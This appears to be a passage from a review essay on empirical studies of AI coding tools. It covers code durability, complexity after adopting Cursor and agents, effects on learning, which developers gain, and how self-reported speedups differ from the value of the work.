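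GitClear, a company that analyses code changes, reported that developers were revising AI-assisted code more often. Later studies that checked this on open-source projects reached conflicting results.

Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, collected 111,969 pull requests that people and five agents opened on GitHub between June and August 2025. From the merged ones they sampled 1,560 commits by each agent and 1,560 by people, and checked whether the added lines were still there three days, one week and three weeks later. After three days, nearly half of the human commits still had every added line intact. The share was lower for every agent at all three points.

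The differences were small. The agents scored between −0.05 and −0.14 on a scale where 0 means no difference and −1 means that every human commit outlasted every agent commit. The comparison also covers only 9,360 commits, far fewer than the headline number of pull requests. Popescu and colleagues usually followed the first commit in a pull request, which comes before any review, so some of the rewriting they measured may be corrections that reviewers asked for.

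*Will It Survive?* (Rahman et al., 2026) tracked 648,959 lines of code in 215 projects for at least five months after the merge, comparing agent and human code within the same project. By the end of 2025, developers or agents had changed 28% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the human lines, with each pull request weighted equally. At any moment, an intact line was 17% less likely to change if an agent had written it (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93). When each line was weighted equally instead, a few very large pull requests dominated the result, and the difference could have been due to chance.

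Rahman and colleagues then repeated the analysis in 88 ways. Code from agents that they class as supervised by a developer, mostly GitHub Copilot, lasted longer than human code in more of these analyses than chance would produce. The result for Devin, which they class as fully autonomous, depended on the statistical method. Devin's code changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses across projects when each line counted as independent evidence, but in only 3 when the researchers accounted for single commits often changing many lines. They found no difference within projects.

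Survival is also an imperfect guide to quality. A line may last because it is correct or because nobody uses the feature, and a developer may change it to fix a fault or to add something new. Rahman and colleagues describe two studies of repairs. Xia and Miller found that agent code changed about as often as human code but had fault repairs at a 49% higher rate. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the odds of needing a confirmed fix within 30 days were 62% higher for agents' pull requests. When Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's method to their own data, the result depended on how they separated repairs from other changes.

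### Complexity after adopting Cursor

A project with many more lines of code may be harder to maintain, even if each AI-written line lasts as long as a human-written one. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, 2025) studied 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, dating adoption by the first commit of a Cursor configuration file.

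The researchers estimated each project's probability of adopting Cursor in a given month from its age and past activity, including detailed data on the previous six months. They matched each adopter with three projects that never adopted Cursor but had a similar probability of doing so and the same main programming language. Some projects matched several adopters, so the comparison group had 1,380 projects. They then used only data from months without Cursor to predict how each adopter would have developed had it not adopted, and compared the predictions with what happened up to August 2025.

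They measured speed by commits and lines added. For quality they used SonarQube, a program that inspects code without running it. It counts warnings about possible faults and gives a complexity score for how hard the code is to follow.

Commits rose by 55% in the first month and 14.5% in the second. Lines added rose to between three and five times their normal level in the first month. After two months, neither increase was distinguishable from zero, but the projects still had about 30% more warnings (95% confidence interval 18% to 44%) and 42% more complexity (27% to 57%) than the researchers predicted.

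Much of the increase in warnings and complexity came with having more code. When the researchers held project size and development speed constant, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings but raised complexity by 9%.

They also estimated how much complexity slows later work. Their coefficient of −0.718 means that when a project's complexity doubles, it adds about 39% fewer lines the next month (1 − 2^−0.718). The paper reports a 64.5% fall, but that is the rise expected if complexity halved (2^0.718 − 1). The measured 42% increase in complexity would reduce lines added by about 22%, far too little to cancel the early gain.

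He, Miller and colleagues also concluded that technical debt could not fully explain the loss of speed. They suspect that many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and gave it up. Projects worked faster in months when developers were still editing their Cursor configuration, although developers may also be more likely to edit it when they are busy. If they are right, projects that kept using Cursor could have kept their early speed.

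Half of the projects had three contributors or fewer, and these small teams may have reviewed code less strictly than a company would. The researchers counted warnings rather than defects, and some warnings are false alarms.

### Autonomous agents, with and without an earlier AI editor

Three members of the same team, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, applied the method to newer tools in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026). They dated adoption from a project's first agent-written pull request and included only projects with at least ten such requests. They split the adopters into 401 projects with no trace of an AI code editor and 117 that had used one before, and compared each group with projects that had a similar history.

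| Average change after adoption | Cursor | Agents, no earlier AI editor | Agents after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +3%, could be chance | +36% | +3%, could be chance |
| Lines added per month | +29% | +77% | −6%, could be chance |
| Warnings in the project | +30% | +18% | +19%, could be chance |
| Complexity of the project | +42% | +35% | +43% |

Projects with no earlier AI editor made 111% more commits and added 216% more lines than predicted in the month of adoption. Six months later they were still adding at least 49% more lines than predicted. Projects that already had an AI editor made 16% to 28% more commits than predicted for about three months, then fell below the prediction. By the sixth month they were making 35% fewer commits and adding 61% fewer lines than predicted.

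Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as diminishing returns, since the editor had already delivered most of the available speed. But the projects with an AI editor were also more popular than those without one, with a median of 423 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) against 68, and popular projects may be slower to accept changes. There were also only 73 comparison projects for the 117 adopters. The confidence interval for their commits runs from a 14% fall to a 23% rise, so the agents could have produced a useful gain.

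Complexity rose in both groups, including the one that gained little speed. Some of the increase may have other causes, since complexity in the projects with an AI editor was already above the predicted level two months before their first agent-written pull request.

### Written instructions for agents

Many teams keep a file in the project with instructions for agents, such as which coding conventions to follow and which tests to run. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) checked which of the same adopters had committed such instructions by November 2025. Of the 509 projects they could still trace, 273 had.

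Among projects that had not used an AI editor before, complexity rose by 27% in those with instructions and by 53% in those without. Warnings rose by 14% and 24% respectively, and commits by 28% and 38%.

The gap in complexity is large, but each estimate is imprecise, and the difference between them could be chance (p is about 0.18 if the two are treated as independent). A bigger problem is that only 3.8% of the projects with instructions in this comparison had committed any before the month they adopted agents. The others wrote them along with the agent's first work or later, possibly in response to poor code, which would make the instructions look less useful than they are.

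The researchers present the link as a hypothesis because teams that write instructions may also test and review more carefully, or use better models. Writing instructions takes little effort, since they are often only a few pages long, and in a separate sample of company projects 74% of such files were never edited after the first commit.

### When someone else extends the code

The most direct test of upkeep is to have another developer change the finished code. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (*Echoes of AI*, 2025) did this in late 2024 with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers.

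In the first phase, participants added a feature to a web application written in Java, some with AI and some without. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned new participants to extend one of the resulting programs without AI. Because these participants had not written the code, the time they took reflected how easily a stranger could understand and change it.

AI reduced the median time in the first phase by 30.7%. In the second phase, people working on AI-assisted code were slightly faster than those working on code written without AI, but the difference could have been due to chance. The AI-assisted code also scored slightly higher on CodeHealth, a CodeScene measure that lowers the score for more than 25 kinds of structural problem. That difference was statistically significant only when the original author was a habitual AI user. Borg works for CodeScene, but the main measure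 was time, which doesn't depend on the company's product.

This is good evidence that developers using the tools of 2024 could work faster without leaving a noticeably worse program for the next person, though it does not rule out a small difference. Participants mostly used autocomplete and chat, and none handed the whole task to an autonomous agent, so a person had probably read or shaped more of the code than is usual in late 2026.

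The result is also compatible with the Cursor study. Everyone in the first phase built the same feature, so the tools had little chance to make the program much larger. Among Cursor adopters, most of the extra warnings came from extra code. Developers may find an AI-assisted feature as easy to extend as a handwritten one and still have more to maintain if their team builds twice as many features. Borg and colleagues recommended further research on excess code and on developers who put less thought into what they write.

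### Failures after release

DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys people in software teams every year about how often software fails in use. SonarQube's warnings and the time someone new to the code needs to change it don't measure this. DORA measures throughput (how often and how quickly a team releases changes) and instability (how often a release causes a failure or the team has to make an unplanned release to fix a fault).

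In DORA's 2024 report, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 1.5% fall in throughput and a 7.2% fall in stability. The 2025 report linked AI adoption to higher throughput but still to lower stability. The change in the throughput result may reflect better tools or more practice with them, but the reports can't separate the two.

These are correlations in survey answers. A team under pressure to release quickly may both adopt more AI and break more things, and a team with good automated tests may be able to use AI heavily without trouble. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues note that in DORA's earlier research, practices such as continuous integration, in which developers merge and test small changes often, predicted delivery performance better than any particular tool did.

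### Finishing the task without learning it

When software fails, someone has to know how it works to fix it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether using AI reduces what developers learn from their own work. The trial was part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

One experiment involved 52 people who had used Python for more than a year but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half could ask a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

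People who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who had not (p = 0.01). The paper also reports the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, so that group learned more even though some of its members did not finish.

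The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. People without AI made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned. Developers need the same skill to check an agent's work.

Participants' speed and scores seem to have depended on how they used the assistant. The four who had it write everything were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes, and scored 39%. The seven who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and scored 65%, about as well as the group without AI. Another four, who repeatedly asked it to find or fix their errors, took 31 minutes and scored 24%. But participants chose these approaches themselves, so those who asked conceptual questions may have scored higher because they were keener to learn.

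Anthropic describes the participants as "mostly junior", but more than half had been coding for seven years or more. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience, which suggests that experienced developers who use AI with an unfamiliar library may also learn less about the library.

The trial found no slowdown from AI and did not test whether people lose skills they already have, though Goedecke observed in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that people were treating the paper as proof that AI makes you slower and dumber. An engineer who has maintained a payment system for ten years may keep her knowledge of it while agents write the new code, or she may gradually lose it. Finding out would take a trial lasting months, with participants working on a system they already know.

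The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure how much either group would remember a month later. Participants earned a flat fee and were told to work fast, which gave them little reason to study the code. A developer who expects to maintain her code at work has more reason to understand it. However, Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, because a developer can get finished code from an agent with even less thought.

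## Which developers gain: three meanings of experience

A developer's "experience" can mean years of programming, familiarity with the particular code, or practice with the AI tool, and a developer can have a lot of one and none of another. The common claim that experienced developers gain less from AI coding tools than beginners do is therefore ambiguous. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) cites a 39-study review that concluded that AI's effect on productivity depends heavily on the developer's experience and, separately, on how well she knows the code.

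### One developer, three predictions

Suppose the online shop hires a developer who has programmed for twenty years but has never seen the shop's code or used an agent. To change the invoice code by hand, she would need 150 minutes to work out how it fits together, 60 to write the change and 30 to test it. A colleague who has also programmed for twenty years, and who wrote the invoice code, could skip the first 150 minutes. A beginner who is also new to the code would need 120 minutes to write the change but would otherwise take as long as the new hire.

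Autocomplete halves the writing time. An agent cuts the time spent understanding the code to 50 minutes and the writing time to 10, but describing the task and reading the result add 40 minutes.

| Developer | By hand | With autocomplete | With an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty years, new to the code | 240 minutes | 210 (13% saved) | 130 (46% saved) |
| Twenty years, wrote the code | 90 minutes | 60 (33% saved) | 80 (11% saved) |
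| Beginner, new to the code | 300 minutes | 240 (20% saved) | 130 (57% saved) |

Based on her years of programming, the new hire should gain less than the beginner. She knows the code less well than her colleague does, so she should gain much more than her colleague from an agent but less from autocomplete, which speeds up only the writing, a small part of her task. She may gain little at first because she has had little practice with the tool. If she loses an hour to badly described requests, the agent saves her 21% of her time instead of 46%.

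The beginner saves 57% only if he can check the agent's work as quickly as she can. If he needs another 100 minutes to find a fault that she would have seen at once, his saving falls to 23%.

### Years of programming and seniority

Early evidence suggested that AI tools helped less experienced programmers more. *One Developer Is All You Need* reports this result for the 2022 trial in which programmers wrote a web server with Copilot.

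Cui and colleagues found the same pattern in the company experiments with Copilot, although they could compare groups of developers only at Microsoft. Developers there with less than the median tenure, which was between two and four years, completed 39% more pull requests with Copilot, and those with longer tenure completed 13% more. By job level, junior developers gained 40% and senior developers 7%. Demirer, one of the researchers, says in Walsh's *How generative AI affects highly skilled workers* that for more experienced developers "we actually don't see much of an effect".

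The data support only a weaker claim, because neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.21 for time at the company and 0.13 for job level). Developers who had been at the company longer were also more likely to stop using Copilot after trying it, which lowers their average gain even if it helped those who kept using it. Time at Microsoft also doesn't measure years of programming, since someone who joins after fifteen years elsewhere counts as new.

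Demirer and colleagues studied a much larger sample of GitHub developers, which they split into quarters by how many commits each made per week before adopting a tool.

| Activity before adoption | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | +85% | +217% | +105% |
| Second quarter | +26% | +113% | +35% |
| Third quarter | +21% | +79% | +17% |
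| Most active quarter | +21% | +62% | +7% |

For every generation of tool, the gain in commits shrinks as GitHub activity rises. But a veteran whose employer keeps its code private can look less active on GitHub than a student who publishes every exercise. The table is therefore better evidence of how the gain varies with the amount people publish than with how long they have been programming.

In *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), Daniotti and colleagues measured experience by years active on GitHub and found the opposite pattern. They trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions and applied it to more than 30 million commits made between 2019 and the end of 2024. Then they compared each American developer's output in quarters with more and less AI-written code.

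Daniotti and colleagues found that using AI for 29% of code, the American average at the end of 2024, was associated with 3.6% more commits than using none. The increase was 6.2% for senior developers, and there was no statistically significant change for early-career developers. Yet the newest developers used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced. Only senior developers used AI to try new combinations of software libraries. The researchers suggest that senior developers are quicker to interpret AI-written code and spot its mistakes.

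In Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, Daniotti said that "Beginners hardly benefit at all". That goes slightly further than the data, because an effect that isn't statistically significant may still exist. The classifier's errors also pull all the estimates towards zero, and if it misclassifies beginners' code more often, the study would understate their gain more than that of other developers. The study covers only public Python projects, and it counts commits without measuring their quality.

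The Microsoft result and this one both concern the tools of 2022 to 2024, so a difference in tool generation can't explain why they conflict. They might conflict because they count different people as beginners. A junior developer at Microsoft has passed a job interview and has colleagues who review her code, while a newcomer to GitHub may be a student. The conflict is also weaker than it looks, because the difference at Microsoft could be due to chance.

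Other studies from the same period also conflict. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review, reports that when Italy blocked ChatGPT, the less experienced among 36,000 GitHub users worked faster and their code improved, while experienced users became slightly slower on routine tasks. It also cites a study of 187,489 developers by Hoffmann and colleagues, in which those of lower ability gained more from Copilot.

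With agents, the pattern by seniority is different again. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers who began using Claude Code or Copilot's command-line agent in early 2026. They compared each engineer's merged pull requests in weeks with and without the tools. Mid-level engineers merged about 21% more in weeks when they used an agent on three days, and junior engineers and senior managers gained more than that. By time at the company, the newest and the longest-serving staff gained most. The very large gain among people in their first year may partly reflect new staff settling in, although the researchers left out anyone with less than six months at the company.

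At the company that doubled its pull requests, He et al. found no significant difference in gains between levels of engineer. Ordinary engineers gained 27%, senior engineers 42% and the next level up 39%. Managers gained 86%, probably because many had written little code before. Neither company's data support the claim that gains from agents fall steadily with seniority.

Experienced programmers seem to like working with AI less than newer programmers do. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), people rated programming with and without AI on 26 items. Those with at least five years of experience rated programming with AI lower on 22 items, while the rest rated it lower on 14. Less experienced programmers rated finding and fixing bugs higher with AI. These ratings measure how the work feels, so programmers who dislike using AI may still work faster with it.

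### Familiarity with the code

In METR's first trial, AI slowed developers down most on the tasks they knew best, which is the best evidence that it helps least with familiar work. A developer who already knows what to change has to describe it to the agent, wait, and compare the result with what she would have written.

Developers who don't know the code should therefore gain more, but trials on unfamiliar code had mixed results. The time saved could have been due to chance both for Google's engineers and for people learning the Trio library. In the trial that compared an agent with Copilot, participants were no faster with the agent but solved more than twice as many tasks, so in unfamiliar code an agent may do more to help developers finish tasks at all than to help them finish sooner.

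Evidence from Copilot suggests the opposite. *AI and jobs* describes a study of GitHub projects in which Copilot raised code contributions by 5.9%, and core developers, who know the project best, gained more than occasional contributors. This fits the invented example, where autocomplete saved 33% for the colleague who wrote the code and 13% for the newcomer. It also fits the study's 8% rise in time spent on coordination, if part of the rise came from core developers explaining the project to others.

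He and colleagues found that adopting AI raised a developer's pull requests by 44% in repositories (stores of code) created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% increase could be due to chance. The difference between the two increases is statistically significant (p < 0.01).

New code isn't always unfamiliar, though. A developer who started a project last year may know all of it, while a new hire may never have opened a program written in 2012. The company's newer repositories also use more modern technology, so how well the tools handle the code's language and structure may matter more than its age. Young projects also have fewer unwritten rules for an agent to break.

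### Practice with the tool

Critics of METR's first trial argued that AI tools take long practice to use well. If so, developers should gain more as they use them, and Cui and colleagues tested this with Copilot. In their randomised comparison, the gain in pull requests was 32% in the first three months and 32% afterwards, but both estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large change. In their comparison without random assignment, the gain rose from 2% to 11%.

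For coding agents, He and colleagues found that developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they accumulated AI-written code. By April 2026 the combined gain was about 46%, mostly from accumulated use. Output roughly tripled among the quarter of developers who used AI the most, rose 5% to 26% among average users, and did not rise among light users.

That may not be a learning curve, because developers who complete more work also accumulate more AI-written code, whether or not they get better at using the tool. Time since adoption made less difference than amount of use. The average developer's output was 1.32 times its expected level after three months, 1.27 times after six and 1.41 times after nine.

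Murphy-Hill and colleagues had a similar difficulty. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days, and 50% more in weeks when they used it on five or more. But engineers may use the agent more in weeks full of the small jobs it does well.

Productivity gains that seem to come from users' experience can also come from better models. The gains of the earliest Claude Code users rose only when a stronger model arrived, so Demirer and colleagues attribute the increase more to the model than to the users' learning. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, questioned the same 95 engineers in October 2024 and April 2025. The engineers reported higher productivity both times, but concentration and mental effort got worse. Over those six months, their work shifted modestly from creating code to checking it.

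Part of learning to use an AI tool is knowing which tasks to give it. TFD's reanalysis of METR's late-2025 data found a speedup of 6% overall but 12% on tasks where developers had forecast saving at least an hour, so they could to some extent pick out the tasks where the tool helped more. However, TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a large difference, and it reported no confidence intervals.

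TFD also estimated a separate effect for each developer, with an average of 7% and a high of 25%. The analysis did not test whether the developers who gained most had more practice. Their tasks may instead have suited AI better.

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) is the largest study of skill in directing an agent, covering about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic used a model to rate the user's expertise in each session on a five-point scale, based on how precisely the user framed requests, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent or it corrected them. The rating applies to the task at hand, so a senior engineer asking her first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner, while an accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert.

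| Outcome | Rated novice | Rated intermediate or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Success, with evidence such as passing tests | 15% | 28% to 33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91% to 92% |
| Gave up without any code, among sessions that ran into trouble | 19% | 5% to 7% |

These figures compare sessions with similar kinds of work, estimated value and dates. Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to be enough to get most of the benefit. Having a software job made less difference. In sessions that changed code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

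Anthropic has a conflict of interest because it sells Claude Code, but a more serious problem is that the model judged expertise and success from the same transcript. When an agent misunderstands a request and the user struggles to explain what went wrong, the model may classify her as a novice because the session is failing. The study also has no group without AI. An expert who succeeds twice as often as a novice with AI might have succeeded ten times as often without it, in which case the novice gained more. The study did not measure hours of practice either, so it provides evidence that knowing the subject helps people direct an agent, but little evidence about how long that skill takes to learn.

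### "Experienced developers gain less", premise by premise

The claim needs four things to be true, and they hold to different degrees for autocomplete and for agents.

Experienced developers plausibly have less time to save with autocomplete, because it mainly replaces typing and looking up names, which they already do quickly. Agents also take over the search through unfamiliar code, where twenty years of programming help less. With agents, experienced developers therefore have less time to save only if they already know the code.

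Autocomplete helps developers roughly equally, whatever they know, when its suggestions are a few lines long and easy to judge, though the results from GitHub and Italy suggest that beginners may accept poor ones. Agents probably don't help everyone equally, because a novice who can't tell what went wrong gives up more often, and an agent's changes are larger and harder to check.

METR's participants had many years of programming experience and also knew the code they were working on. This is one reason not to apply the 19% slowdown to everyone with long experience. A veteran who has just changed jobs, for example, doesn't yet know her new employer's code.

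The last condition is that experienced developers use the tools no more, and no better, than others do. In Microsoft's Copilot experiment, about 72% of longer-serving developers adopted Copilot, compared with 82% of newer ones. By 2026 the pattern at Microsoft had partly reversed. Compared with mid-level engineers, the odds of trying Copilot's command-line agent were 13% to 14% lower for junior engineers and about 22% higher for engineers one level above mid-level.

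The claim that experienced developers gain less is plausible but unproven for autocomplete. For agents, the evidence doesn't support it if experience means years of programming, but does give some support to a narrower claim, that developers gain less on code they know very well.

A smaller percentage gain can mean more extra work. In the GitHub study, interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers, who had averaged 0.4 a week, and by 62% among the most active quarter, who had averaged 20.7. That is roughly one extra commit a week for the first group and 13 for the second. The 13 is probably too high, because the very busiest developers gained far less than 62%, but an employer with both kinds of developer could still get most of its extra output from the more active group.

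## Reported speed and the value of the work

Counting commits or pull requests does not show what the extra work is worth, and neither does asking developers how much faster they are. A developer who says that AI makes her three times as fast is comparing the time her work took with her estimate of how long it would have taken by hand. Even if her estimate is right, she may be counting work that would not have been worth doing by hand.

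Suppose the developer at the online shop works 40 hours in a week and believes that the same tasks would have taken her 120 hours without AI. If they would really have taken 90, she worked 2.25 times as fast. She spent 5 of the 40 hours using an agent to build a dashboard of sales by postcode, which would have taken 45 hours by hand. She would never have built it by hand, and it is worth about as much to the shop as five hours of her ordinary work. Her other 35 hours produced what would have taken 45 by hand. The week's work was therefore worth about 50 hours of work by hand, a gain in value of 25%. Better timekeeping would lower her estimate of the speedup from 3 to 2.25 times, but not to the 1.25 times by which the value of her work increased.

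### What technical workers report

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked about speed and value separately. Only 87 of them were software engineers, and most of the others were academics, doctoral students, researchers, founders or managers. On average, the respondents had programmed for 12 years and used coding agents for seven months.

The median respondent reported finishing tasks 3 times as fast with AI, but median estimates of its effect on the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. Respondents estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without it.

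The answers about months and fractions should have agreed, since someone who would have needed two months would have produced about half the value in one. They differed noticeably, so respondents probably found value hard to estimate. METR also asked one of the questions about other years, and the median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to the gain that developers in METR's first trial believed they had at the time, although the trial measured a slowdown.

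METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff know about that gap between belief and measurement and correct for it. They may also overcorrect, or do work that suits AI less.

METR then examined the seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the published work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. One other person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspected that this had increased the quantity of output more than its value.

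Another weakness is that only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to do so.

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams and tried to exclude low-value work by asking only about the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway. The median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with the model Mythos Preview as without any AI, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The estimate still depends on a guess about how long the work would have taken without AI, and Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower.

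### What people would give up to keep AI

If AI really doubled the value of people's work, we might expect them to make large sacrifices to keep it. METR's median respondent would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for one month. Hale (2026) reported in *A shockingly high number of developers say they would pick unlimited AI* that many developers would choose unlimited AI access over a 10% raise in 2027.

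METR considers its own figure weak evidence. It had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate each respondent's salary from their employer and location, and some respondents would have given up more than their entire estimated pay. The employer also gets most of the extra value, so the pay a developer would give up for a tool might depend more on how much less tedious it makes her day than on how much it raises her output.

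Respondents also give up nothing when they answer these questions. For a future survey, METR suggests actually taking AI away from some respondents for a month, asking employers what the tools are worth to them, and asking respondents about other tools they use at work, for comparison.

### Estimating the gain from transcripts

Researchers can estimate time saved from records of real work, without relying on memory. A METR researcher analysed 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions that seven of METR's technical staff ran in January 2026, and estimated two durations for each person on each day.

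The researcher estimated the time spent with AI by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and counting those in which the person had typed at least one message. A window counted once even if several sessions were running. To estimate the time the work would have taken without AI, the researcher had GPT-4o summarise the transcripts and GPT-5 estimate how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the same successful work. The researcher told GPT-5 to count no time for failed or abandoned work, or for setting up the agents.

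The time savings factor is the second time divided by the first. Allowing for day-to-day variation, the factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13.

| Staff member | Average agents running at once | Hours of Claude Code use per active day | Time savings factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.7 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| B | 1.6 | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| C | 1.5 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| D | 1.3 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| E | 1.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| F | 1.4 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
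| G | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

Staff member A often had more than ten terminal sessions open and wrote detailed plans so that agents could work alone for one to three hours. In his most extreme session, he typed two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools. GPT-5 estimated that the work would have taken 785 minutes by hand, 196 times as long as he spent on it.

The researcher calls the factors a soft upper bound on the real gain, partly because GPT-5 probably overestimated the time without AI. GPT-5's estimate was higher than the staff's in most of the 34 cases that had both. It tended to treat a session as successful if the user left without complaining, and it could not tell when a later session redid the same work. It also estimated how long a typical experienced engineer would take, although METR's staff mostly work in their specialities and would be quicker. Several staff members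 estimated their own gain for a few days, and every estimate was below the factor calculated from the transcripts.

Some of the work was also worth less than the time it would have taken by hand. One staff member said that without AI he would not have done 3.5 of the 8 pull requests he checked, and these made up about 47% of the estimated time to do all 8 by hand.

The transcripts also leave out the rest of the day. A researcher who spends four hours on Claude Code tasks at 4 times the speed and four hours in meetings has done work that would have taken 20 hours without AI, so her overall factor is 2.5. The bound is "soft" because AI could have sped up her work outside Claude Code even more, though the METR researcher doubts this was true of these seven people.

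The ten-minute windows could distort the result in either direction. If a developer reads a change for half an hour without typing, the method counts none of that time, but if she types one word and leaves, it counts ten minutes.

### Three measures of the gain

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) defines three measures that separate time saved from value gained. Old tasks are those a developer would do in a typical day before AI, and new tasks are those she does once AI is available, even if she doesn't use it for all of them.

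Gain on old tasks = time the old tasks take by hand / time they take with AI

Gain on new tasks = time the new tasks would take by hand / time they take with AI

Gain in value = value of a day's work with AI / value of a day's work before AI

METR gives the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day, split equally between writing documents and writing pull requests. AI halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't change the time a document takes.

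| Task | Hours each by hand | Hours each with AI | Number per day before AI | Number per day with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Pull requests | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 8 |

Her old tasks took 8 hours by hand and would take 6 with AI, a 33% gain in speed. Her new tasks take 8 hours with AI and would take 12 by hand, a 50% gain.

If she spends her time well, the gain in value must lie between the two. With AI she could finish her old day's work in six hours and spend the remaining two hours on more of the same, producing a third more of everything. She will choose a different mix only if it is worth at least as much, so the gain in value is at least 33%.

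She would need a 12-hour day, 50% longer than the one she has, to match her new output of four documents and eight pull requests by hand. But in 12 hours she could also write six of each, if that was worth more. The longer day is therefore worth at least as much to her as AI is, so AI raises the value of her work by at most 50%.

The exact figure depends on how well pull requests can replace documents. METR supposes that the value of her day is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests. The value then rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.66, a gain of 41%.

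The three measures differ much more when AI greatly changes how long a task takes. In METR's more extreme example, a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI, while a document still takes one hour. With AI, the engineer goes from writing four documents and 0.8 of a pull request a day to writing four of each.

| Example | Gain on old tasks | Gain in value | Gain on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
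| Pull requests take half the time | +33% | +41% | +50% |
| Pull requests take a fifth of the time | +67% | +124% | +200% |

In the second example, the engineer can truthfully say that her day's work would have taken three times as long by hand. But the value of her work has risen to only 2.24 times its old level, and she would finish her old tasks 1.67 times as fast. METR expected its survey to show such a gap between speed and value, and was surprised that it was not wider.

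### When the ranking fails

Cunningham and Whitfill derive the ranking for a developer who divides a fixed number of hours among tasks to produce as much value as possible. They also assume that AI makes no task slower and that doing twice as much of everything doubles the value. The developer must know how much AI helps with each task, or she will divide her time badly.

Suppose a developer completes four bug fixes and four new features a day, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a bug fix and does nothing for features, but she believes the reverse. She therefore spends seven hours on features and one on bug fixes, completing seven features and two fixes. This work would have taken nine hours by hand, a gain of 12.5%. Her original eight tasks would take six hours with AI, a gain of 33%. If the value of her work is again proportional to the square root of the number of features times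 the number of fixes, it has fallen by 6%. The developers in METR's first trial made a similar mistake when they kept using AI on work that it slowed down.

Value may also not rise in proportion to output. If the shop needs only four documents and four pull requests a day, the two hours that AI saves add nothing to what the shop receives, although the gain on old tasks is still 33%.

The ranking can also fail when a developer chooses work for reasons other than its value today. She may use AI on tasks where it helps little because she wants to learn how to use AI. Her employer may also reward the wrong thing. If it wants twice as many pull requests, she has a reason to choose work that produces many of them, even if other work matters more.

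### Work done only because AI made it cheap

The gain on new tasks is most misleading for what Cunningham and Whitfill call Cadillac tasks, which people do only because AI has made them faster. Cunningham (2026) explains the idea behind the name in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* by imagining that a Cadillac now costs the same as a Toyota, while other cars keep their prices. A buyer who switches to the Cadillac gets a better car, but he hasn't saved its old price, because he would never have paid it.

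One of the two METR researchers began using Claude Code to build apps for himself once Anthropic's Opus 4.5 could produce a working app on the first try. Such projects could have taken months for someone without the skills. Cursor and an earlier Claude model had already reduced the effort, but not enough for him to start.

Suppose one of his apps would have taken 200 hours by hand, 20 hours with the earlier tools and half an hour now. Since he built it only once it took half an hour, it is worth more than half an hour of his time to him but less than 20 hours. Crediting AI with saving him 199.5 hours therefore overstates the gain at least tenfold.

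Cunningham makes the same point with a hypothetical machine that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. Someone who never bought gold before might now spend 1% of his income on it. At the old price, he would have needed about twice his income to buy everything he now buys, but the machine has not made him twice as rich.

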